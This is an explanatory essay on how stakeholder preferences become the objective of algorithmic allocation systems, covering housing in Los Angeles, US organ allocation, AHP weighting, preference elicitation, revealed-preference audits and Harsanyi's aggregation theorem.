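# Whose preferences an AI allocation system should optimise: turning stakeholder input into an objective

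## How an allocation system comes to have an objective

An allocation system decides who receives something scarce, such as a donor kidney, a subsidised flat or a delivery of donated food. Experts long wrote the rules by hand, but hospitals, cities and charities increasingly use an algorithm that scores each candidate or possible plan and picks the highest. The quantity the system maximises is its allocation objective. It might be a weighted sum of survival, waiting time and some measure of fairness, and somebody has to choose it. The stakeholders are everyone whom the allocation affects or who answers for it, including recipients, professionals, officials and the wider public. There are four competing views about how to set the objective: that accountable officials should set it, that the system should average utilities learned from individuals, that learned models of the stakeholders should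 vote, and that preferences cannot settle the matter by themselves. US organ allocation has the longest record of trying to turn stakeholders' views into a score, but housing is the easier place to begin.

### One flat, many applicants

*Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports that Los Angeles had about 75,000 homeless people in January 2024 and 22,266 permanent housing units, most of them already occupied. When a unit falls vacant, someone must decide who moves in. For years the decision started from a questionnaire about housing history, risks, daily functioning and health, which produced a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. Under the cut-offs given in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020), people who scored 12 or more were to get permanent supportive housing, meaning an affordable home with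 health care and other services attached. Those who scored 8 to 11 were to get either that or short-term help with rent, and those who scored 7 or less were to get only the rent help.

To use "most vulnerable first" as an objective, an allocation system needs a measure of vulnerability. Los Angeles used a questionnaire score, but the questionnaire's creators never meant it for matching people to homes, and White clients tended to score higher than others. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, which is in charge, now uses the score only to decide who is eligible.

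Researchers have proposed replacements with different aims. Johnston and colleagues describe one algorithm that gives priority to people it expects to cost public services the most, and another that tries to reduce the number of families who become homeless again. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) presents a third, which maximises the number of people who leave homelessness. It assigns each person to a queue for one type of help and serves each queue in order of arrival. Better data would improve the predictions of all three algorithms, but it would not help anyone choose among their aims.

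Even after the aim is fixed, someone must also choose what to equalise across racial groups. In Los Angeles, Black and White people received housing at similar rates, but Black people returned to homelessness almost twice as often. Johnston and colleagues showed 13 local policymakers two versions of the third algorithm, one that equalised the rate at which racial groups received supportive housing and one that equalised the rate at which they left homelessness. Earlier work had found that a policy is very unlikely to achieve both kinds of equality at once. Both versions added about 300 exits from homelessness. The policymakers liked these gains but could not agree on which version to prefer.

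Any system that ranks applicants has to trade one criterion against another. If one applicant has greater need and another has waited longer, putting either first trades need against waiting time. Points make these trades visible. *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation* (2026) uses an invented housing score that gives 1 point for being a veteran, 2 for a disability, 2 for homelessness, 1 for having a family and 2 for a clean tenancy record. Each number is a weight, which sets how much a criterion counts. With clean records, a disabled applicant and a veteran with a family both get 4 points, so a disability counts as much as military service and a family combined. Less comfortably, a veteran with a home and a clean record gets 3 points, while a homeless applicant with a bad record gets 2. That ordering follows from adding the points, even if nobody intended it.

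Agencies can avoid counting points by using strict priority, under which any difference on the first criterion outweighs every difference on the rest. This amounts to giving the first criterion an overwhelming weight, and it can widen gaps between groups. In an illustration in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026), strict priority gave refugees a 26% higher chance of housing than other applicants, and a weighted version cut the gap to 13%. Other systems combine their criteria in stages. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) uses data from a large US county that sorts people into queues by their predicted risk of homelessness and then houses people from each queue in order of arrival. Choosing a lottery is also a decision about weights, because it gives need and waiting time none.

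### Utilities, rankings and social welfare

A utility function is a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options a person prefers. Researchers on allocation mostly use the linear kind:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ measure an option on n criteria, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights the person places on them. Sorting the options by utility gives a ranking.

A ranking contains only ordinal information, which is the order of the options. Cardinal information also includes how much better one option is than another. Suppose two tenants both rank a flat near work first, a flat near family second and a hostel bed last. One rates them 100, 90 and 0, and the other rates them 100, 10 and 0. Each tenant can either take the family flat for certain or toss a coin for the work flat or the hostel bed. If the ratings measure strength of preference in the usual technical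 sense, the coin toss is worth 50 to both tenants, so the first should take the family flat and the second should toss the coin, a difference that no observer could have predicted from their rankings alone.

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to infer their utility function or ranking. An interviewer can ask which of two options a person prefers (a pairwise comparison) or how strongly they prefer it. Vayanos and colleagues note that survey designers often favour pairwise comparisons because people make fewer errors with them. These comparisons can still reveal weights if the linear model holds. When a person picks x over y, the analyst learns that u(x) is greater than u(y) and can discard every set of weights that implies the opposite. A few dozen well-chosen questions leave only a small region of possible weights.

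Comparisons do not fix the scale of a person's weights. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying all of a person's weights by the same positive number leaves that person's ranking unchanged. Analysts therefore make each person's weights sum to 1. This is harmless for one person, but across several people it gives someone who barely cares about the outcome much the same influence as someone whose home depends on it. More comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish the two.

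To get from individuals to a group, economists use a social welfare function, a formula that combines individual utilities into one measure of how good an outcome is for everyone together. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, write the whole problem in one line:

maximise W(U₁(d), …, Uₙ(d)) over all feasible d

An allocation d gives each of n people some share of the resource, Uᵢ(d) is the utility of person i under it, W is the social welfare function, and "feasible" covers limits such as the number of flats. The choice of W can change which allocation ranks higher. If one allocation gives two people utilities of 50 and 50 and another gives them 90 and 20, the second ranks higher when W is the sum of utilities (110 against 100), but the first ranks higher when W is the utility of the worst-off person (50 against 20). Chen and Hooker cite a delivery-routing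 model for food banks whose welfare function combines the amount of food each agency receives with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) distinguish two easily confused tasks: weighing considerations, such as need against waiting time, and merging different people's judgements. An official who writes a points system alone does only the first, but an agency that surveys a thousand residents has to do both. If the agency reports only the final weights, readers cannot tell whether a low weight on waiting time means that residents generally cared little about it or that a minority who wanted it to count for more was overridden.

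### Five choices behind a learned objective

An agency that learns its objective from people instead of writing it down must still decide whom to ask, what to ask them, which model to fit to the answers, how to combine the models and who approves the result. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) groups most of these decisions under standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find them out) and aggregation (how to merge them). He argues that designers must settle all three at the start, because any process for settling them would itself need rules for who takes part and how. He gives the example of women's suffrage, which women in the United States and elsewhere first gained when men voted to grant it.

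The heart transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues had 26 respondents, drawn from academic communities. That is weak support for a national organ policy, and a different sample might well have produced different weights. The people running a project usually choose whom to consult. In *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) reviewed 56 publications on participatory AI and interviewed 12 people who had worked on them. They found that project owners often, if not always, decided who counted as a stakeholder and what role each one played.

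The heart study showed respondents two possible results for the whole transplant system, rather than asking which patient should come first. Each result was described by six measures, such as life years gained per donor and survival on the waiting list. Vayanos and colleagues designed a similar exercise for housing officials, though they tested it with simulated answers. Their candidate policies had 17 attributes, 14 of which concerned fairness. Whoever draws up such a list has great power over the outcome, because an attribute left out of the questions cannot be given a weight.

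The choice of model is partly technical and partly moral. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that with no restriction beyond "more is better", finding the best option for even two people can require information that grows exponentially with the number of criteria, so they assume linear utilities. Under linearity, a large enough gain on one criterion that carries any weight makes up for a loss on any other. A respondent who believes that no number of extra life years could justify shutting out a disadvantaged group cannot express that belief in this model, and the software will still assign her a finite weight.

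The study combined the 26 sets of weights by taking their mean, which Zilberstein and colleagues call one of many possible strategies. Baum and Slavkovik argue that choosing how to combine the weights is itself a moral decision, since different procedures can turn the same answers into different policies.

The remaining step is approval. The heart policy has so far run only in a simulator, on records from 2019. For systems that people will use, the first collective decision in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) is whether to build the system for this purpose at all, and it comes before any training. Delgado and colleagues found that public bodies often could not offer that choice, because legislation already required the tool and left open only how to use it. Formal approval may not bind anyone in practice, either. One of the Los Angeles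 policymakers told Johnston and colleagues that when a politician calls about a particular client, staff have to act, whatever the client's score.

### Own interest and impartial judgement

An applicant who has waited nine years, asked which housing policy she prefers, may choose the one that puts the longest wait first, because it houses her. If the city asks her what is fair to everyone, she may choose differently. Both answers are sincere, and they look the same in a dataset. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, called the first kind of preference subjective and the second ethical. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, describes a spectator who forms ethical preferences by imagining herself in each person's place in turn.

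The wording of a question can shift answers between personal and social preferences. Wickramasekera, Ta and colleagues (2025), in *Using Discrete Choice Experiments (DCEs) to Compare Social and Personal Preferences*, ran two nearly identical surveys in the United Kingdom. In one, 1,020 people chose between life situations for themselves; in the other, 3,009 people chose which situation policymakers should try to bring about for a group of others. Physical and mental health, loneliness and neighbourhood safety carried similar value in both surveys, but housing quality and employment did not. Poor housing was the worst outcome in the social survey but came just behind poor physical health in the personal one. People choosing for themselves preferred being out of work, for example through retirement, to caring for a sick relative, while people choosing for others reversed that order. The social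 task was also harder, with 15% of respondents unsure of their answers, against 9% in the personal survey. Neither survey made people choose between rivals for the same flat, where self-interest would presumably have more influence.

In organ allocation, self-interest may be strong enough to distort the preferences people report. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) warns that surgeons, patients, donor families and administrators have conflicting objectives, so their stated preferences may not reflect their ethical priorities. Rogowski and John (2024), in *Preferences as fairness judgments*, worry instead that personal preferences and judgments about society overlap. A parent's own preferences already include the good of a child, and a question about what is "better for society" doesn't specify for whom it is better. They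 are right that no survey will separate the two cleanly. Designers still have to write the question one way or the other, and the UK results suggest that the wording matters for housing.

Impartial people also disagree. *Street-Level AI* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which 458 online participants, with no stake in the result, compared pairs of homeless households. Some favoured households at higher risk of becoming homeless again, while others favoured those at lower risk. Seeing an algorithm's predictions pushed undecided participants towards favouring lower-risk households, so the tool changed some of the preferences that a designer might have wanted to learn.

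### Five stakeholders and three housing policies

Suppose a city must choose between three ways of letting its vacant flats. Policy A houses the most urgent cases first. Policy B houses the people whom a flat is likely to benefit most. Policy C houses whoever has waited longest. Five stakeholders rate each policy from 0 to 100, and their utilities, invented for the purpose, are these:

| Stakeholders | A: most urgent first | B: greatest expected benefit | C: longest wait |
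|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the five, each | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| The other two, each | 0 | 90 | 100 |

Which policy does the group prefer?

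## The view that accountable officials should set the objective

On one view, the city's housing officials should treat the five sets of ratings as advice, choose a policy themselves and answer for the result. The group's preference would not bind them, however the city calculates it. The officials may know something that none of the five stakeholders had any reason to think about, for instance that a grant pays for half the flats on condition that the most urgent cases come first.

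### Why officials might be the right people to decide

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes organ allocation policy in the United States, has worked out this position in unusual detail. Its lung committee wanted to stop sorting patients into fixed classes, based partly on distance from the donor, and instead rank the candidates for each donor organ by a single weighted score, called a composite allocation score. Alcorn (2020), in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Organs Project*, explained that the committee would invite patients, donor families and professionals to compare the criteria before it chose the weights, but would "not be bound to the majority perspective", because its proposal had to comply with federal law.

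That law rules out some objectives a majority might like. Federal regulations require allocation policies to follow sound medical judgement, make the best use of organs, avoid futile transplants and promote patients' access. They also forbid policies that depend on where a patient lives, except to the extent those aims require it. If most respondents wanted donated lungs to go to local patients, giving proximity enough weight to achieve that would probably be unlawful.

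Officials also learn things about a system that a survey respondent is unlikely to know. The committee's data showed no relationship between the distance a lung travelled and its recipient's survival, although one would expect lungs that travel further to do worse. The time an organ spent without a blood supply also varied widely at any given distance. The committee considered a criterion for this time but left it out. It also rejected a plan to let a hospital give an offered lung to any of its patients whose score came close to the top candidate's. The plan would have saved negotiating time, but members feared that hospitals would use high-scoring "magnet candidates" to attract organs for other patients.

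Another argument for this view is that a public body can lose its funding over a bad choice, while there is no comparable way to hold a thousand survey respondents accountable if their average answer turns out badly. In November 2024, according to Los Angeles County's *Development Process*, voters approved Measure A, a half-cent sales tax for housing and homelessness services that reserves 1.25% of its revenue for accountability, data and research. The measure requires regular checks on whether the system is meeting its goals, and the county used a community preference survey to help decide what to evaluate. LAist reported that elected leaders have also voted to withdraw hundreds of millions of dollars a year from the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority.

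These tools are imprecise, though. An agency cannot tell from a budget cut which of its weights was wrong, and homeless people and transplant candidates make up a small part of any electorate. Answering to politicians can also mean doing them favours, and the Los Angeles policymaker described politicians phoning about particular clients. The 13 officials whom Johnston and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about which kind of racial equality to prefer, so a city that leaves the objective to officials still has to combine several people's judgements.

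Alcorn also conceded that patients are "just as capable" as professionals of making value judgements. That seems right, and it narrows the case for officials. Their legal duties and knowledge of the constraints give them no special insight into how to weigh a year of waiting against a year of life. The case is strongest where the law has already settled part of the objective and where someone has the power to reverse a mistake.

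### From importance ratings to weights

An official who has the final say still needs a numerical weight for each criterion in the score. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, derives these weights from judgements about pairs of criteria. The OPTN used AHP both to collect the public's views and to inform its committee. Rebecca Goff, a researcher at UNOS, the non-profit that then ran the network, said in its *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation* that her colleagues chose AHP because a patient's or donor's family could use it as easily as a clinician could.

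The participant compares two criteria at a time and says which matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 9. A 1 means they matter equally, and 3, 5, 7 and 9 mean that one matters moderately, strongly, very strongly or extremely more. Even numbers are for judgements in between. Suppose an official rates urgency 3 times as important as survival after transplant and 5 times as important as proximity, and rates survival 2 times as important as proximity. The analyst enters these answers in a grid and fills the opposite cells with their reciprocals, because if urgency counts 3 times as much as survival, survival counts a third as much as urgency.

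| | Urgency | Survival | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Survival | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Proximity | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Column total | 1.53 | 4.5 | 8 |

To get the weights, the analyst divides each entry by its column total and averages across each row. For urgency this gives (0.652 + 0.667 + 0.625) / 3, or about 0.65. Survival gets 0.23 and proximity 0.12. Saaty's own procedure uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, which is the set of weights w that satisfies

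Aw = λw

where A is the matrix and λ its largest eigenvalue. Here both procedures give the same weights to three decimal places.

The official's answers do not quite fit together. If urgency counts 3 times as much as survival, and survival 2 times as much as proximity, then urgency ought to count 6 times as much as proximity, but she said 5. AHP measures this kind of slippage. With perfectly consistent answers, λ equals the number of criteria, n, and it rises as the answers conflict. The analyst calculates a consistency index,

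CI = (λ − n) / (n − 1)

and divides it by the average index for random matrices of the same size, which Saaty put at 0.58 for three criteria. In this case λ is about 3.004, the index is about 0.002 and the final ratio is about 0.003. Saaty's usual limit is 0.10. Had the official called urgency and proximity equally important while leaving her other answers alone, the ratio would have been about 0.32, and the analyst would have asked her to think again.

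Passing the check means only that the answers agree with one another. Someone could pass it with weights that no court or patient group would accept. The number of questions also grows quickly, since n criteria need n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 45 for 10 criteria.

Small changes in the ratings can change which patient comes first. Suppose two invented lung candidates are scored from 0 to 1 on each criterion. Ann scores 0.9 for urgency, 0.4 for survival and 0.2 for proximity, and Ben scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. With the official's weights, Ann comes first with 0.70 against Ben's 0.64. If the official had rated urgency twice as important as survival and three times as important as proximity, the weights would have been about 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, and Ben would have come first with 0.68 against 0.64. Most people probably could not say with confidence whether urgency matters twice or three times as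 much as survival, particularly when they are asked about abstract criteria rather than the deaths and life years that would follow.

### Letting officials choose between whole policies

Vayanos and colleagues designed a method for Los Angeles housing officials that shows an official two policies, described by their expected results, and asks whether she prefers the first, prefers the second, or is indifferent. Officials at the city's homelessness authority had told the team that they repeatedly had trouble identifying their own priorities. The method doesn't ask for importance ratings because most people can choose between two policies but can't easily write down a full set of trade-offs.

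Each answer rules out some of the weights the official might have. Many older methods choose the question that will shrink the remaining set fastest, but Vayanos and colleagues care only about uncertainty that could lead to a bad recommendation. One version of their method uses regret, the utility an official loses by getting the recommended policy instead of the one that is best under her true weights. For each answer to a possible question, the program finds the weights that would remain and the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across them. It scores the question by the answer that leaves the larger regret, then selects the question with the lowest score. Planning a whole sequence of questions this way is too hard to compute, so the interactive version looks only one question ahead.

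People give inconsistent answers, especially when two policies are nearly as good as each other. Vayanos and colleagues handle this with an error budget. Suppose policy X scores 0.8 for effectiveness and 0.3 for fairness, while policy Y scores 0.5 and 0.7. An official who prefers X must, if she answered without error, put a weight of at least 0.57 on effectiveness. If the program allows for an error of 0.07 in her comparison of the two utilities, it keeps every weight above 0.47. More generally, when she prefers x to y on question k, the program requires

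u(x) − u(y) ≥ −εₖ

where εₖ is the error in that answer, and the errors across all questions must add up to no more than a fixed total, Γ. The analyst sets Γ from an estimate of how noisy the answers are. This suits an official who wavers between close options. It would cope less well with one who misread a question, since a single large error could exceed the budget and lead the program to discard her true weights.

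For the case study, the team used records of 22,165 single adults from 16 communities, so the data were not limited to Los Angeles. They estimated how many people would still have a home a year later under each of 25 policies, and how the results would differ by race, age and gender. Each policy was a short decision tree, in which the answers to a few yes-or-no questions about a person set their chance of receiving each type of help. Two of the 17 attributes describing each policy measured how easy its tree was to understand.

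The researchers drew the weights of 50 simulated officials at random. When the officials answered consistently, the interactive method found each one's best policy after 7 questions. When their answers contained errors, it recommended a policy that ranked sixth or better out of 25. With all the questions fixed in advance, one well-chosen question limited worst-case regret better than 10 random questions typically did. These results suggest that the method could take little of officials' time, but the researchers gave the simulated officials linear preferences, which real officials may not have.

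*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) reports a later test on real people, though not housing officials. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, compared policies for assigning scarce resources to COVID-19 patients. Questions chosen by the method led to the preferred recommendation for 21% more workers than random questions did. This is encouraging, because the method could easily have failed with people whose preferences were muddled.

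The method's mathematics does not require an official to answer the questions. The USC Center for AI in Society, which developed the method, describes it as a way to learn the priorities of stakeholders in general. An agency could put the same questions to tenants, so choosing to question its leaders instead needs a justification, such as their legal duties.

### Reading weights out of past decisions

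Revealed preference analysis uses officials' past decisions, which often number in the thousands, to estimate how much weight they gave each factor. Suppose two patients are alike except that one is 200 miles closer and the other scores 20 points higher for urgency. If an agency ranks the closer patient first, it has treated being 200 miles closer as worth at least 20 points of urgency. One such ranking sets a limit on the weights, and several thousand can be enough to estimate them fairly closely.

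The OPTN applied this idea to its match runs, the ordered lists of candidates that a computer produces for each donated organ. The analysis compares the patient in first place with everyone below, then the patient in second place with everyone below her, and so on down the list. A common statistical model for such data gives the chance that person i comes top of those remaining as

P(i first) = exp(u(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(u(xⱼ))

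where u is a weighted sum of the person's characteristics and the sum covers everyone not yet placed. The analyst looks for the weights that make the actual lists most likely. UNOS's researchers used more than 6,000 matches, many with thousands of candidates, and produced a simple score that was 80–90% correlated with the real rankings.

An ordering can hide two different motives. A programme may put a group near the top because its members benefit most, or because the programme favours them regardless of benefit. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, separate the two by first estimating how much each household gains. Their model gives the value of helping household i as

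Sᵢ = w(xᵢ) × (b₁Δ₁ᵢ + b₂Δ₂ᵢ + … + a)

Each Δ is the programme's effect on one outcome, such as consumption, and each b is the value of that outcome. The term a is the value of giving the help regardless of its effects, and the welfare weight w(xᵢ) measures how much the policy favours households of type xᵢ. If only the effects matter and a policy ranks two households equally when one would gain twice as much, it implicitly gives the household that would gain more half the weight of the other.

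They tried the method on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20. The government had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to start early, so the researchers could compare families with and without the money. They then analysed the poverty score that ranked 7,767 households. The score placed indigenous households high on the list, but those households also gained more from the payments. Once the researchers allowed for this, the implied welfare weight on an indigenous household was about 17% lower than on a similar non-indigenous one.

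The method needs at least one characteristic that affects how much a household benefits but that officials would have no reason to favour for its own sake. For PROGRESA, the researchers used details of family composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. Without such a characteristic, an analyst could not tell from the ranking alone whether a household ranked highly because it would benefit more or because officials favoured households like it, and would have to assume one effect to estimate the other.

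Once an analyst has separated the two, officials can see which households a stated aim would favour. Björkegren and colleagues calculated that a version of PROGRESA designed only to improve school attendance would have given priority to richer and smaller households, while one designed only to raise consumption would have put much more emphasis on indigenous households. A minister who calls education the programme's main purpose might want to know that. In a 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents, the team also found that respondents valued children's health more than the policy implied. But ranking households by the respondents' preferences would have cut sick days only from 0.645 to 0.634 per child a month, so the officials' choices in the 1990s were close to what the respondents wanted.

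Another thing that decisions can reveal is how much an official cares about the worst-off person compared with the total. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, assume that the official's social welfare function is a power mean:

M(u) = (w₁u₁ᵖ + w₂u₂ᵖ + … + w_d u_dᵖ)^(1/p)

Here u₁ to u_d are the utilities of d people, and the weights add up to 1. When p is 1, the official maximises the weighted average. As p falls, low utilities matter more, and at minus infinity only the worst-off person counts. For example, if two people have equal weights, an official who chooses utilities of 50 and 50 over utilities of 90 and 20 shows that her p is below about 0.6, while the opposite choice shows that it is above. Further choices narrow the range of possible values for p.

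Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the number of such comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of d when the analyst already knows how much each person counts, and roughly in proportion to d log d when the analyst must learn that too. Random mistakes in the official's recorded choices increase the number needed. If a quarter of the choices are wrong, the bound implies about four times as many comparisons. For a country of 100 million people, the calculation could require too much computing power to be practical.

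Their experiments used utility functions that other researchers had learned from 18 people involved in a US food donation service, together with decisions from a simulated official whose p they had chosen. With enough data and little noise, the method recovered the person weights well. From pairwise choices, it recovered p less reliably when p was negative, meaning that the official gave strong priority to the worst-off. A city could therefore learn that its officials cared a lot about its neediest residents without learning exactly how much.

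### Does learning from the past repeat its mistakes?

An agency that takes its objective from past decisions may make old prejudices permanent. A system that treated Los Angeles's old housing matches as evidence of what officials value could learn the questionnaire's bias in favour of White clients, and keep applying it after the city had stopped using the score for matching.

Deleting race from the data would not solve this. Björkegren and colleagues warn that if a policy is racially biased and the analyst leaves race out, the bias may show up as a preference for an income level that correlates with race. An official might find that preference reasonable and approve it. They advise including any characteristic that might have influenced decisions, even one that nobody should use, so that the bias shows up under that characteristic. Error causes a similar problem. If officials ranked a group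 highly because they overestimated how much it would benefit, their mistake will appear in the results as a preference for that group.

The OPTN's lung committee considered giving priority to offers that a hospital seemed likely to accept based on its past behaviour, which would have placed organs faster. It decided against this partly because it did not want to reinforce poor acceptance practices.

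People who defend revealed preference analysis reply that the old weights already affect decisions, and that nobody can object to a weight they can't see. The lung analysis supports them. It found that the distance between the donor's hospital and the candidate's affected a patient's place on the list more than any other factor, including the score for medical urgency and expected survival. Alcorn told UNOS that many people "were shocked". They had known that geography mattered, but the old rules expressed it through zones and classes, and no one had been able to quantify its effect. Björkegren and colleagues call this use of their method a "value audit".

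The reply is a convincing defence of audits, but it doesn't justify copying the weights into the next system. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that a learned function could imitate a successful decision-maker in future dilemmas, but accept that this raises ethical questions if the model is wrong. They argue that restricting the function to power means reduces the risk. This restriction offers little protection against bias, because a power mean can give one person a tenth of another's weight and still fit past decisions perfectly.

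The OPTN's plan mostly separated the two uses. The committee would compare the weights in its old policy with the public's stated priorities and its legal obligations, ask why they differed, and then test new weights in simulations. But Alcorn also listed the old weights as a possible backup if the community deadlocked. If the committee had used them, proximity would have kept its heavy weight because nobody could agree on a replacement, although patients could at least have seen that weight and objected to it.

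How much an audit helps people challenge a policy also depends on how robust its findings are. The negative weight on indigenous households in PROGRESA turned positive when the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead of on a logarithmic scale. It also turned positive when they used only the list of who was eligible instead of the full ranking. In both versions the weight was still much smaller than the raw ranking would suggest, so the broad lesson holds. But because the sign changes, a ministry and a group campaigning for indigenous families could each quote a defensible version of the same analysis. An agency that publishes a value audit ought to publish the alternative versions too. Otherwise, the people it invites to challenge its weights will see only the version it chose.

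## The view that learned individual utilities should be averaged

A city that did not want its officials to pick among the three housing policies could average the stakeholders' ratings. Policy A (most urgent first) averages 36, policy B (greatest expected benefit) 48 and policy C (longest wait) 40, so B wins. Three of the five stakeholders prefer A, but moving from A to B lowers the rating by 40 points for each of them and raises it by 90 for each of the other two, a difference that a majority vote would ignore.

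On the utilitarian view, the agency learns a utility function for each person, averages the functions and has the system maximise the result. If the utilities are linear, the average is also a weighted sum, and each of its weights is the average of the individuals' weights. Software can use it directly as an allocation objective. Chen and Hooker recommend maximising social welfare partly because it accounts for how much each person gains or loses, which comparisons between groups can miss. But their framework allows many welfare functions besides the average, so a utilitarian still has to justify adding utilities.

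### Harsanyi's theorem

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that Mill, Sidgwick and other utilitarians took adding for granted, and they credit Harsanyi with the first compelling argument for it. His aggregation theorem is about choices under risk, which suits allocation, since nobody knows in advance how long a transplant patient will live or whether a tenant will keep her flat. It has three assumptions:

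- Each person's preferences between gambles obey expected utility theory. Roughly, this means that she values a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
- The group's preferences, or those of an official who chooses for it, obey the same theory.
- If everyone finds one option at least as good as another, so does the group, and if at least one person also strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it too. Economists call this the strong Pareto condition.

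From these it follows that the group must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

Each u is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, meaning that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected u. Each a is a positive number, and the constant b does not affect the ranking.

To see what the theorem rules out, suppose an official judges every outcome by its worst-off tenant. She can give two tenants utilities of 40 each, or toss a coin that gives one 100 and the other 0. Both tenants prefer the toss, which gives each an expected utility of 50. But both results leave someone at 0, so the official values the toss at 0 and overrules them. If she instead judged the toss by the tenants' expected utilities, she would value it at 50. That is more than she values either result, which would violate expected utility theory. An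 official who adds utilities avoids both problems, because she values the toss and each of its results at 100, and the equal split at 80.

Some people would accept the second problem. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that if two people have equal claims to one indivisible good, tossing a coin for it is better than handing it to one of them, even though the results are equally good. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend Harsanyi on other points but call such objections weighty. An agency that runs a housing lottery because it thinks lotteries are fair agrees with Diamond, so it has a reason to reject the theorem's second assumption.

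*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that an official who violates the Pareto condition only slightly must still follow a rule close to a weighted sum.

The theorem also limits how an objective can include equality. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about what goals to give an advanced AI, argues that designers who accept the theorem's assumptions should not add a separate term for equality. That seems correct, but equality can still count in the sum. If people care about how evenly a system treats different groups, their utility functions will include that concern.

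A bigger limitation is that the theorem does not fix the weights. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that if people's preferences are diverse enough, any preference a planner could have will match some linear combination of their utilities. Requiring positive weights rules out some of these combinations, but in the housing example an official could still choose any of the three policies and satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions. Policy A wins if each of the three stakeholders who favour it counts more than 1.5 times as much as each of the other two. Policy C wins if each of those two counts more than three times as much as each of the three, and Policy B wins at ratios in between.

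Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He imagined an observer with an equal chance of becoming any member of society, who would choose whatever gave her the highest expected utility. Her expected utility is the arithmetic mean of everyone's utilities. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes his claim that the conclusion follows "without any additional ethical postulates". The philosopher John Rawls thought that someone in this position would instead protect herself against the worst outcome. The observer also needs a common scale of utility to compare being one person in a hostel with being a different person in a flat, and neither of Harsanyi's arguments provides one.

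### Do the numbers measure benefit?

The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. The tenant in the earlier example would take a flat near family rather than toss a coin between a flat near work and a hostel bed. She may get almost as much out of the family flat as the work flat, or she may get much less out of it but hate gambling with her home. Her choices, and therefore her utilities, could be the same in either case. If a city adds them to other people's, it may be rewarding her for caution. Fleurbaey and Mongin quote Sen's complaint that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" for social welfare to be the sum of.

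John Weymark, another economist, added that the choice of scale is a convention. Any other numbers in the same order describe the same preferences, but a sum of the old numbers will usually not be a sum of the new ones. *Harsanyi's trick* makes a similar point about the remoteness of a trip, which one could measure in kilometres or in the logarithm of kilometres. Both measures put trips in the same order, but no score can increase linearly with both.

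Harsanyi replied that Sen was asking people to act as utilitarians while refusing to call themselves that, an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". This is a good answer for an agency that only wants a consistent way to decide, because if it accepts the three assumptions, it must maximise some weighted sum of these numbers, whatever it calls them. The reply is less useful to an agency that wants to tell the three losing stakeholders that policy B is right because the other two benefit more.

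Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, gives Harsanyi a better defence and calls the dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" were probably too vague to settle whether one improvement in a person's life was twice as large as another. On her view, Harsanyi offered a way to make these words precise, and there was no existing exact quantity for him to confuse with something else.

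Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen with a proof. They imagine an old-fashioned utilitarian who has a measure of each person's well-being and ranks risk-free outcomes by adding it up. They then suppose she can extend this ranking to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions. By his theorem, her extended ranking must also be a weighted sum of the utilities that people reveal in their choices between gambles. The two sums therefore rank the risk-free outcomes identically. If people's situations can vary independently enough, this is only possible when each person's well-being and revealed utility are the same quantity, up to a choice of unit and zero point. The proof is valid, but it will not persuade anyone who shares Diamond's doubts, because it relies on the assumption he rejected.

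Neither defence shows how one person's unit of utility compares with another's. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, and Fleurbaey and Mongin admit that the weights in their own result may be unequal. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) explains that the theorem could not guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utilities already had a meaning. Anyone who averages learned utilities has to choose those scales.

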